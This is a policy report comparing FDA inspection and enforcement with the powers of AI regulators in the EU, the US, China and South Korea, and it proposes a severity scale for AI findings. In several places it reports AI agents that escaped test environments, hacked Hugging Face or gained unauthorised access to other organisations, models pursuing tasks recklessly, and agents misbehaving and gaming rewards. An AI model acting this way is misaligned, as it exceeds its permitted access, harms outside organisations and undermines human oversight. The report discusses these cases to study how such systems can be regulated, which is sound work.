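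The FDA tells its device staff to start from an OAI grade when faults are serious, systemic or repeated and there is evidence of harm or a significant risk to patients. One example is a firm's failure to correct a significant fault from an earlier inspection. If the faults are unlikely to lead to defective devices, the grade is typically VAI. The inspections office proposes an OAI grade and the device centre reviews it, considering recalls, injury reports, the firm's history and the quality of the firm's correction plan.

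Device law also allows civil fines, but the FDA can fine a firm for breaking the quality rules only if the departure was significant or knowing, or if it created a risk to public health. It cannot fine a firm for insanitary conditions if the devices themselves are not defective. The agency's published list of responses to violations at drug factories does not include civil fines. Drug enforcement therefore lacks the layer that Ayres and Braithwaite placed between a warning letter and criminal prosecution, and the FDA relies on blocking a firm's new products or its imports.

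### The range of responses

The table lists the responses to a drug inspection from mildest to most severe. Figures for the rarer responses come from a sample of 163 drug inspections that ended in OAI between October 2022 and March 2023. An FDA official presented the sample at a conference, and Farquhar (2023) reported the figures in *Enforcement Trends*.

| Response | Who decides | Court needed? | Recent count |
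|---|---|---|---|
| Untitled letter | FDA | No | 2 of the 163 |
| Regulatory meeting | FDA management | No | 85 in 2025, on all drug compliance matters |
| Warning letter | FDA, with the drug centre's agreement | No | More than 125 to drug manufacturers in 2025 |
| Withheld approval | FDA | No | 12% of nearly 10,000 submissions received in fiscal 2024 and 2025 |
| Import alert | FDA | No | 76 firms added over CGMP concerns in 2025 |
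| Seizure of goods | Justice Department asks, judge orders | Yes | None reported among the 163 |
| Injunction or consent decree | Justice Department asks, judge orders | Yes | 1 of the 163 |
| Criminal prosecution | Justice Department | Yes | None reported among the 163 |

The FDA uses untitled letters for violations that may not meet the threshold for a warning letter, and it does not necessarily publish them. In a regulatory meeting, FDA managers discuss the violations with the people responsible for them. The meeting can replace a letter, accompany it or follow it. Device warning letters fell from a record 164 in 2012 to 24 in 2018 as the agency came to depend on meetings, according to Citeline's *Compliance Corner*. A meeting may get a firm to correct its violations faster than a letter would, but other firms learn little from it because it is private.

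A warning letter is the FDA's main tool for getting prompt voluntary correction. Officials should send one only for violations that could lead to enforcement if the firm does not correct them. The agency treats the letter as informal advice that does not commit it to further action, so it holds that firms cannot sue over one. This makes the letter easy for the agency to use, although customers and investors can read it. The FDA's drug centre sent 314 warning letters in 2025, but more than 180 concerned unapproved or misleadingly labelled drugs.

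Withholding approval affects far more products. When a company applies to sell a new drug or change an existing one, the FDA can refuse while a factory named in the application has an OAI grade. Of the nearly 10,000 submissions received in fiscal 2024 and 2025 that needed a factory assessment, the FDA had declined to approve 28% by May 2026. Problems at the factory accounted for 43% of those refusals, or 12% of all the submissions. More than half of the factory refusals involved a site that already had an OAI or potential OAI grade. The FDA can withhold approval without going to court, and the firm can often avoid the sanction by using another factory. The sanction doesn't affect a firm that never applies for approval. About 46% of the drug factories on the agency's list make only products that don't legally need approval or are sold unapproved, although most of these sites produce medical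 gases.

The FDA can use an import alert to keep a foreign factory's products out of the United States without visiting the factory first, though it can exempt particular drugs. Of the 76 firms it added to its CGMP alerts in 2025, 55 were added because of a records request, a failure to answer one, or tests on samples. RAPS (2025) reported a wider count by an FDA official of 126 import alerts in fiscal 2025.

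The FDA needs a federal court to impose its most severe sanctions, and the Justice Department brings these cases on its behalf. A seizure puts the goods in the court's custody. An injunction can shut a factory until it complies, and in a consent decree the firm agrees to such terms. Under the device manual, an injunction is the usual choice for a firm that keeps deviating despite past warnings, and staff should ask for a temporary restraining order if there is a serious health hazard. The FDA therefore has to persuade a judge before it can close a factory in the United States, although it can cut a foreign factory off from its American customers through an administrative decision. The agency has more power of its own over devices, because it can order a firm to stop distributing and then recall a device that could cause death or serious harm. For drugs, its published list mentions only recommending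 or requesting a recall.

Officials need not work through these responses in order. They can use several at once, and the manual sets out when they may act without a warning letter:

- the firm has repeated a similar violation after the agency notified it of the earlier one;
- the violation was intentional or flagrant;
- there is a reasonable possibility of injury or death;
- the firm had adequate notice in some other way and has not corrected the fault.

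The manual also lists wilful false statements to the government, which a firm cannot take back, as a reason to go to court. The possibility of injury is enough by itself, so the FDA can take a cooperative firm with a clean record to court if its product is dangerous. Braithwaite's presumption in favour of dialogue included no such rule. But many faults in a drug factory could cause injury, so the wording leaves officials a great deal of discretion, and firms cannot tell from it in advance which faults will lead to court.

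### Why a bad grade often brings no sanction

In the sample Farquhar reported, 26% of the OAI inspections led to a warning letter, 24% to a regulatory meeting and 19% to an import alert. The FDA took no enforcement action in 29%. The remaining three led to the consent decree and the two untitled letters. These shares add up to about 100%, so the official seems to have counted each inspection under a single response, which may hide cases where the agency used two.

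The 29% covers only the worst grade over six months, and it was unusually high. Farquhar believed this was because many of these factories made essential medicines, including drugs for COVID-19, and the FDA did not want to cause shortages. The agency openly considers medical need and the risk of shortage when it chooses a response, so it can grade a factory as unacceptable and still decide that closing it would hurt patients more. If the grade alone determined the response, a regulator would be tempted to soften the grade to avoid the sanction, and buyers would then know less about the factory.

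Even without a sanction, an OAI grade allows the FDA to withhold approvals and export certificates, and the firm may lose government contracts. The FDA will generally change the grade only after verifying the corrections on site, which can take a long time. It can also sanction a firm without grading it, as it did with the firms it put on import alerts after a records request or a laboratory test.

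The FDA's two stages do not fully separate how dangerous a fault is from how the firm behaved. Device staff base the grade on both the public health significance of the faults and the manufacturer's response, including its corrections. Drug staff can downgrade a potential OAI after reading the firm's reply. Two factories with the same fault can therefore get different grades because one wrote a better plan. This gives firms a reason to reply quickly and in detail, but it makes the published grade a poor measure of severity. An AI regulator could avoid the problem by recording the severity of a finding before the developer replies and considering the reply only when choosing a sanction. In the dispute over Fable 5, officials published no judgment of either the danger or Anthropic's attitude, so outsiders could not tell which had led to the order.

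Counts of grades and sanctions also change with the agency's policy. Device warning letters fell from 81 in fiscal 2015 to nine in fiscal 2019, and Brennan noted that a parallel fall in OAI grades might mean better compliance, a more lenient agency, or both. Judging an AI regulator by the number of letters it sends will involve the same ambiguity.

### The Purolea letter

In April 2026 the FDA applied this procedure to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a homeopathic drug maker in Livonia, Michigan, that had relied on AI. Investigators inspected the firm from October 28 to 30, 2025. *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the warning letter dated April 2, describes insects, filth and leaves in the building. The firm had released products without testing them for harmful microbes and had not properly tested its ingredients. It was also selling remedies for shingles and genital herpes that the FDA had never approved.

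Purolea had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production records. The violation was that nobody had checked these documents, though CGMP rules require a factory's quality unit to review them. The letter contains no objection to the use of AI in itself. When investigators told the firm that it had never validated its production process before distributing its drugs, it replied that it had not known validation was required because its AI agent had never mentioned it. This excuse had no legal force, since FDA policy presumes that the people who run a regulated firm know their responsibilities.

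DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) describes the warning letter to Purolea as the first time the FDA had cited a drug manufacturer for relying improperly on AI to meet its CGMP obligations. An attorney quoted in Eglovitch's *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) did not think the letter meant that the agency opposed AI. The letter supports that view, because it allows Purolea to use AI again if it resumes production, provided that an authorised person in its quality unit reviews and clears the output.

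Purolea had answered its Form 483, but the FDA judged the reply inadequate because it included no evidence of corrections. The agency sent the warning letter even though Purolea had also promised to stop production and distribution. Unexpired drugs that the firm had already sold were still in circulation, so the FDA asked how it would check them and whether it would recall any that failed. The FDA gave Purolea 15 working days to reply and warned that seizure or an injunction could follow without further notice. The threat to withhold approvals probably mattered little to a company that sold unapproved remedies.

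This case is modest evidence about AI enforcement. Purolea would probably have received a warning letter for its dirty building and untested products even without using AI, and the letter concerned a firm that used AI badly, not the company that built the AI. The case does show that a general rule can cover a new technology. The FDA did not need a regulation on AI agents, because an existing rule already required the quality unit to review such documents, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

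### How far the comparison holds for AI

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) drew on the FDA's oversight of medical products to suggest how governments could regulate foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. The AI Now Institute published a study of the FDA's lessons for AI regulation in 2024. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell warned in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that simply copying the FDA's approval system would suit the most advanced models poorly, partly because the product to be approved is hard to define and the possible harms are so uncertain. These objections apply less to inspection, because a regulator can check whether a developer's safeguards and records are in order without first deciding whether a model is safe.

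Inspection needs a written standard. For each manufacturing violation at Purolea, the FDA could cite a numbered rule that the firm could look up. Investigators at an AI developer will often have only the company's own policies to judge it against. Those policies may be enough for faults like Anthropic's filter gap, where a promised control was not running, but relying on them lets the company decide how demanding its inspection will be unless the regulator sets a minimum. The FDA's rules are a useful precedent for that minimum because many of them specify who must check what, and such requirements go out of date more slowly than technical limits.

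Factory inspection is a weaker guide when the fault lies in the model itself. On a Form 483, device investigators can record that a firm's procedures for controlling design are inadequate or that it did not follow them, but not that the design is unsafe or ineffective. The FDA judges the design mainly when it reviews the product for sale. A jailbreak is closer to a design fault than to a lapse in procedure, so an AI regulator that borrowed only the inspection system would have no established way to grade it. It would also lack one of the FDA's most widely used sanctions, refusing to approve a firm's next product, because that is possible only where the firm needs approval to sell it.

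An AI regulator would also work on a much smaller scale than the FDA. The FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* lists 13,711 registered drug establishments and 29,178 device establishments in fiscal 2025, and 3,732 routine and for-cause inspections. That is about one inspection for every eleven or twelve establishments, so the agency has to choose where to send its investigators. An AI regulator would have only a handful of leading developers to watch and could inspect each of them several times a year, but it would learn much less from its statistics. If it inspected five developers four times a year and gave OAI grades at the FDA's rate of 18%, it would have three or four bad grades to compare each year. Each decision would become a precedent, and each developer would know which competitor had received a milder response.

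The FDA hesitates to close a factory when patients have no other source of a drug. An AI regulator would face a more severe version of this problem because there are so few suppliers. Hundreds of millions of people may use a single AI model, and some businesses build products on it. They can often switch to a rival, but not immediately. If the regulator separated grades from sanctions, it could still publish a bad grade when it judged that suddenly halting the model would do more harm than the fault.

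Every severe sanction works differently on a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it behaves, than on a drug. A batch of tablets has a location, a lot number and an expiry date, and officials can stop it at the border or seize it from a warehouse. A manufacturing fault may affect only a few batches, whereas a fault in a model is present in every copy. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, it can withdraw or repair the model for everyone at once, as Anthropic did when it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in one evening. Purolea's drugs, by contrast, stayed on the market after production stopped. But if the developer has published the weights for download, a recall will not bring them back, and seizing one copy leaves all the others in use. The FDA's sequence of inspection, letter and follow-up can therefore work for a model that the developer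 hosts, but for a downloadable model the regulator has to inspect and escalate before release, because afterwards it can change only what the developer does next.

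## What AI regulators can order today

The European Union and California both have laws that target the companies building the most capable AI models. As of December 2026, the EU can ask a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for refusing. California's AI safety law allows penalties of at most $1 million per violation and gives the state no power to stop a model.

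### The European Union's powers over models

The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models separately from the products that companies build on them. Developers have had to document their models since August 2025. Those with the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harm to health, safety, security or society. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office. For the first year the office could only talk to developers, because its enforcement powers did not begin until August 2, 2026. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes these technical dialogues as a "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases in which talking is not enough, much as responsive regulation recommends.

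Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three formal powers that escalate. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act covers requests for documents and information. If the answers don't settle whether a developer complies, *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can then request measures from the developer.

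Under the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for evaluating models, access can extend to a model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and anything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. When METR assessed Anthropic, the company could redact the evidence, but a developer that withholds access from the Commission risks a fine. The FDA's basic method is to inspect sites in person, but these articles do not give officials a right to enter a model developer's offices.

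Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to meet its duties on matters such as documentation and copyright, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Read literally, the article allows a request to reduce risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, but allows a request for a recall whenever it is necessary and appropriate. EU law's general requirement of proportionality would probably force the Commission to justify a recall at least as carefully as a request to reduce risk, but Article 93 itself does not require this.

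A developer can avoid a formal request by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission can make these commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. It can reopen proceedings if the developer breaks its commitments or gave misleading information. The FDA similarly relies on a firm's promises while keeping a record, but an EU commitment has legal force.

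Under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to developers with a turnover below €500 million, and one with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission must find that the developer intentionally or negligently broke the Act, withheld information or access, or failed to carry out a requested measure. It weighs the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments the developer has made. The article does not mention earlier violations.

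Before the Commission fines a developer, it must send its preliminary findings and give the developer at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. The Commission has five years from the violation to impose a fine. If the conduct continues or recurs, the five years start only when it stops. Each investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts the period, up to ten years in total.

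The Commission can also order interim measures before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence on its face points to one. The EU can therefore skip the middle steps of the enforcement pyramid when waiting would be dangerous.

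The emergency power has two weaknesses. It requires an infringement as well as a danger, so it is poorly suited to cases where a developer has broken no rule but its model turns out to be dangerous. The Commission would then have to rely on Article 93. The power also appears in the Commission's own procedural regulation, not in the Act, and Article 101 does not list defying an interim order among the conduct that can lead to a fine. A developer might argue in court that the Commission had given itself a power that legislators never granted.

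### Products built on a developer's own model

A 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave the AI Office a fuller set of powers over products such as chatbots when the same company or corporate group makes both the product and its underlying model. The office can begin with a simple request for information, which the company may decline to answer, though any answer must be correct. It can then require an answer by formal decision, inspect the company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. If it finds a violation, it can order a correction by a set date, impose a fine and add a penalty for each day the company fails to comply. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall the product.

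The daily penalty can reach 5% of the company's average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, that is about €2.7 million a day. At that rate, the penalties would take 219 days to match a fine of 3% of annual turnover, whatever the company's size. They are still useful because, unlike with a single fine, the company pays more for each day it delays. For models, Article 101 mentions periodic penalties only in passing and does not set an amount or explain when the Commission may impose them.

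The rules on fines for products also give more weight to a firm's behaviour than the rules for models do. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII* reproduces Article 99, which requires regulators to consider all relevant circumstances, including the firm's cooperation, its efforts to reduce the harm, and whether it reported the violation itself. Article 101, which covers models, lists none of these factors. A developer that reports a serious fault in its own model to the AI Office therefore has no written assurance of a lower fine, which weakens the incentive to report.

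The fuller set of powers applies to duties that address less severe risks. The same amendment postponed most requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, the office can use these powers mainly to enforce the Act's bans on certain practices and its transparency rules. Model developers have a duty to control catastrophic risks, but the law does not provide for inspecting them or define a daily penalty for them.

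### The first European cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on August 24, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies in the EU, had found the office very cooperative until then. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, counted more than 30 recipients but dated the requests to September 1. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which should help it find faults that companies do not report.

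The Commission then publicly mentioned its strongest power. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall"), quotes spokesman Thomas Regnier, who told journalists on September 11 that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. They had asked about OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, which had broken into an outside organisation. Ayres and Braithwaite would have preferred to leave the threat unspoken, but a regulator with six weeks of experience and no record of sanctions may need to remind companies that it has this power.

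In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. During the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission was still asking questions by November 24, when *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) was published. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report of December 4 that the Commission could open formal cases against both companies that month or in January.

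So far the office has followed the order that responsive regulation recommends, moving from dialogue to voluntary documents to formal requests in about five months, and a formal case is the likely next step. Five months is tolerable if the companies have already contained the danger, but much less so otherwise.

Lawyers told Euronews that the Act might not apply. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and these agents escaped during tests. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can recall a model but has little power over the tests in which a more capable one might escape. The Commission could reply that a developer with a model already on the market must manage that model's risks continuously, which includes testing it safely. That argument would be weaker for an unreleased model.

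### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

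Under SB 53, the state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in less than half an hour. But the law does make a company's own promises enforceable, because breaking its published framework is a violation. If a framework promised that certain filters would run on every platform, a gap like Anthropic's could lead to a penalty without anyone proving harm, though the company can still write a vaguer framework next time. The law also defines critical safety incidents narrowly, mostly in terms of death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a model breaking into another company's computers without hurting anyone would probably not count.

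New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and sets similar duties for developers of the same size. They must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. This is the clearest provision for repeat violations in any American frontier AI law, but $3 million is a small sum for a company of this size. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 allowed penalties of $10 million and $30 million, and it barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor lowered the penalties, removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

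Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, will add a regular source of findings. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. Unlike a one-off incident report, they could show whether a developer fixed a fault found the year before, though their value will depend partly on who chooses and pays the auditors.

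The EU's voluntary code of practice for model developers allows two days for reporting a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and up to 15 for serious harm to health. All these American and European deadlines govern how quickly a company must tell the authorities, not how quickly it must repair the fault.

The state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Scholz's model predicts that developers will cooperate less with a state if they expect a court to strike down its law.

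### Federal powers in the United States

Federal officials have relied on older laws. The June order against Anthropic used export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreigners and provide no graduated responses to an unsafe product. Mills reported that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September to create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and set penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. The bill has not become law.

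The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had confirmed the subpoenas in October. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A company that breaks a published safety promise may therefore violate federal law even though no federal AI statute covers the promise.

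The FTC cannot fine companies for most first violations of this general law. It usually negotiates a consent order, which often lasts 20 years, and can seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it. This system gives more weight to repeat violations than any of the new AI laws do. The first order also has a purpose beyond punishment, since it defines exactly what the company must do from then on. But the process is slow, because the agency must investigate and then negotiate or litigate before it has an order to enforce. If the danger is urgent, it can ask a federal court for an injunction.

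### China and South Korea

China has the most direct sequence from warning to halt. Its rules on generative AI services offered to the public took effect in August 2023. If other laws do not already set a penalty, regulators can warn a provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the fault by a deadline. If the provider refuses, they can order it to suspend the service, which follows the enforcement pyramid's central idea of escalating when a company will not comply. In serious cases they can skip the earlier steps. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, so the authorities can hold up a company's next product, much as the FDA withholds approvals. But the same rules require AI output to reflect "core socialist values", so these powers also serve censorship. China's rules show that a government can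 write such a sequence into law, but they are poor evidence of how well it would work in a regime concerned only with safety.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. The science ministry can investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation, but the maximum fine for disobeying is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines. The fine gives large developers little reason to obey an order, though they may do so anyway to protect their reputation and their access to Korean customers.

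### The powers side by side

| Regime | Mildest response | Middle responses | Strongest response | Who decides | Do past violations count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, models | Dialogue or information request | Evaluation, request to reduce risk, binding commitments, fine up to 3% of turnover | Request to withdraw or recall; emergency order to keep a model off the market | European Commission | Fining rules do not name them |
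| EU, products on the developer's own model | Simple information request | Inspection, order with a deadline, fine, daily penalty | Withdrawal or recall | AI Office | Fining rules do not name them, but all relevant circumstances count |
| California | No formal step below a lawsuit | None | Penalty up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general sues, court decides | The limit stays the same |
| New York, from January 2027 | Oversight by a new state office | Penalty up to $1 million | Penalty up to $3 million | Attorney general sues, court decides | Yes, the limit triples |
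| US Federal Trade Commission | Demand for documents or testimony | Consent order | Court injunction; fines for breaking an order | FTC and federal courts | Yes, breaking an earlier order brings fines |
| China | Warning or public criticism | Order to correct by a deadline | Suspension of the service | Cyberspace regulator and other ministries | Refusal to correct leads to suspension |
| South Korea | Investigation | Corrective order, fine up to 30 million won | Order to stop the violation | Science ministry | The legal limit stays the same |

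The EU lacks clear enforcement steps between a fine and a halt. The Commission has nothing like the FDA's power to withhold approvals, so it cannot refuse a developer's next model because of an uncorrected fault in the current one. Its closest power is to ask a developer to "restrict" a model's availability. The Commission could use this to limit a model to vetted customers, or to have the developer disable one dangerous capability for everyone but leave the rest working. Article 93 does not define "restrict," however, and the Commission has not yet shown how it would use the power.

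A halt is also weaker than it looks if the only penalty for ignoring it is another fine. If a developer earns 20% of its worldwide turnover in the EU, the maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover equals about 55 days of its EU sales. A company that expected a withdrawal to last a year might lose less by refusing and paying, at least until the Commission fined it again. Companies would be reluctant to defy a recall so openly, and halting a service would also save some running costs. Still, daily penalties matter most at the top of the pyramid, where the law on models leaves them undefined.

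In the EU, the Act also has no equivalent of the FDA's published warning letter, a milder enforcement step. When Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the first information requests in October, she did not name the companies. Private requests protect a firm that may have done nothing wrong, but other developers learn little from them about what the Commission considers a fault.

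The gap is wider in the United States and has a different cause. State attorneys general can impose penalties that the largest developers would hardly notice, while the federal government showed in June that it could shut down two models in an evening. No American authority holds both kinds of power, and few hold anything in between. A federal official who thinks a $1 million penalty is inadequate can try private pressure, a slow consumer protection case or a lawsuit before a halt, but little else. Ayres and Braithwaite illustrated the same problem on a much smaller scale with their example of five offences and two penalties.

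### Principles under close supervision

Most of these powers enforce broad duties, such as assessing and reducing systemic risk. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argued in *From Principles to Rules* that regulators should start this way. Specific rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they can quickly go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better when the regulator does not yet know which safety measures work. Schuett and colleagues therefore recommended that governments first require developers to follow high-level principles, closely supervise how they do so, and urgently build the expertise needed for that supervision. Over time the requirements would probably become more specific.

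This advice rests on three main assumptions: the risks are poorly understood and change fast, many safety practices are new, and developers are best placed to improve them. The third is the most contestable, because developers know enough to find better safeguards but have a commercial reason to settle for cheaper ones. Close supervision is meant to counter that temptation, since without it a principle relies largely on developers' good intentions.

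How a regulator should escalate also depends on whether it is enforcing a specific rule or a broad principle. If a rule requires a developer to keep a log for six months and the log does not exist, the finding is clear and an immediate fine is fair. If the duty is to reduce risk adequately, the developer may honestly have believed that it complied. The regulator then uses the first finding partly to explain what the principle requires, so a mild response is more suitable, and a sanction becomes fairer the second time. The regulator should publish that explanation, because otherwise other developers can claim the same ignorance. The EU has the broad duties and the dialogue, but its requests are private and do not yet build up public guidance.

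### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, proposed that the law focus on the companies that develop the most advanced AI, not on individual models. Many current laws apply once a developer trains a model with more than a certain amount of computing power. They considered this a poor trigger because developers can improve a model after training or spread the work over several models, and because the amount of computing power that signals danger keeps changing. They suggested that a threshold based on a company's total spending on AI research and development, such as $1 billion a year, would identify the right developers more reliably and spare smaller ones.

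Their case is even stronger for enforcement. Anthropic's filter gap and the summer's escapes from test environments were failures of company practice that could recur with any later model. A developer may replace its leading model several times a year. If a regulator files each finding under the model, a new release starts with a clean record, but a file on the company would show that the same control had failed before. Duties that covered a company's testing and security would also avoid the dispute in Brussels over whether the AI Act applies to a model that is not yet on the market.

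This approach has its own drawbacks. A spending threshold would miss a small firm that cheaply copied or modified a dangerous model. A regulator that supervised only companies would also still need some power over individual models, since halting everything a company offers because of one faulty product would harm millions of users without improving safety. SB 53 already combines company-level and model-level regulation, with a computing threshold, a revenue threshold and duties that cover the company's whole safety framework. A regulator could combine them in enforcement too, by recording findings against the company but halting only the dangerous model.

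## Grading the severity of an AI finding

A regulator that keeps a file on each company needs severity grades that mean the same thing for every company. A word like "serious" can cover at least five judgments: how much harm a fault could do, how likely that harm is, whether anyone could undo it, how good the evidence is, and how much the company is to blame. The first three belong in the severity grade. Officials should record their confidence in the evidence separately, beside the grade, and consider blame only when they choose a sanction.

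### Five judgments in one word

A finding's severity grade should reflect both how much harm the fault could cause and how likely that harm is. Almost any fault in a powerful model could lead to disaster through some unlikely chain of events, while a fault that is certain to cause trouble may waste only a few hours of a user's time. Only the harm a fault adds to what people could already do should count. For example, Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 looked less dangerous once Anthropic had shown that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

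A loss that people can repair is less harmful than one they cannot. Reversibility also affects how long a regulator can safely wait to act. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which disclosed the filter gap, covers reversible and irreversible threats from the company's models separately.

Confidence, the chance that a finding is right, is easy to confuse with likelihood, the chance of harm if the fault is as described. Suppose a tester gets dangerous weapons advice from a model once and cannot repeat the result, while an auditor proves that a company deletes its safety logs a month early. If officials blend confidence into the grade, they may grade both findings "moderate", although the weapons result needs an urgent second test and the logging fault needs a repair. Officials have to combine the two only when they decide whether to halt a system before the facts are clear. If they think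 there is a 20% chance that the fault is real, and a 5% chance that a real fault would cause harm during talks, the overall chance of harm is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%.

A blended rating can also hide a loss of confidence. According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated AI research at "low" but was noticeably less confident in it, because models scored too close to the maximum on its best task-based tests for those tests to reveal further progress.

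Culpability covers what the company intended, what it knew and how much care it took. It is a good reason to punish one firm more than another, but it does not change the danger to the public. Culpability and danger are easy to confuse in AI because people describe models in words that normally assign blame. Anthropic called some of its models' behaviour reckless, meaning that they kept pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. That tendency is a fact about the system, and it makes harm more likely. Whether Anthropic should have noticed it earlier is a question of culpability.

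### Scales already in use

When a firm recalls a product, the FDA assigns the recall to one of three classes according to the hazard, regardless of the firm's conduct. Its staff consider whether injuries have already occurred, who is exposed, how serious the harm would be and how likely it is. Inspection grades such as OAI, by contrast, can depend partly on how well the firm responded to the inspectors' findings.

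The EU's rules for overseeing airlines sort audit findings into two levels. Level 1, the more serious, covers dangers to safety, but it also covers some misconduct whatever its effect on safety, including falsifying documents to obtain a certificate and refusing inspectors access after two written requests. A good argument for this is that an authority that cannot trust an airline's records cannot know whether its aircraft are safe. But the same grade then covers both dangerous aircraft and dishonest managers. An AI regulator could record obstruction separately and grade it by the danger it might be hiding.

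Reward Hacking in the Wild has published 3,607 user reports of AI agents misbehaving. The collection, *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, grades severity almost entirely by whether the user could recover the loss. An AI classifier assigned the grades and nobody verified the reports, so the 3.4% rated severe is a poor guide to how often agents cause severe harm.

| Scale | Gravest | Intermediate | Mildest |
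|---|---|---|---|
| FDA recall classes | Class I: a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious adverse health consequences or death | Class II: the product may cause temporary or medically reversible harm, or the probability of serious harm is remote | Class III: the product is not likely to cause adverse health consequences |
| EU airline findings | Level 1: a significant non-compliance that lowers safety or seriously hazards flight safety | None | Level 2: a non-compliance that could lower safety or hazard flight safety |
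| Reward Hacking in the Wild | Severe: irreversible or critical harm | Significant: real cost to recover. Minor: recoverable loss | Negligible: no real damage |

AI law defines grave events but has no comparable scale for faults. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition has no grades of severity, and it does not cover faults that have not yet caused any of these harms.

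### A three-level scale

The FDA's recall classes adapt well to AI, with one change. The FDA puts a remote chance of serious harm in its middle class, which makes sense for a tablet that might injure a few patients. An AI finding that involves even a small chance of mass death deserves the highest grade.

- **Critical:** there is a reasonable probability of death, serious injury or other serious harm that nobody could undo, or a credible route to mass casualties, even if the chance is small.
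- **Serious:** the fault could cause harm that people can repair only at real cost, or there is a remote chance of grave harm short of mass casualties.
- **Minor:** the fault is unlikely to cause more than a loss that people can easily repair.

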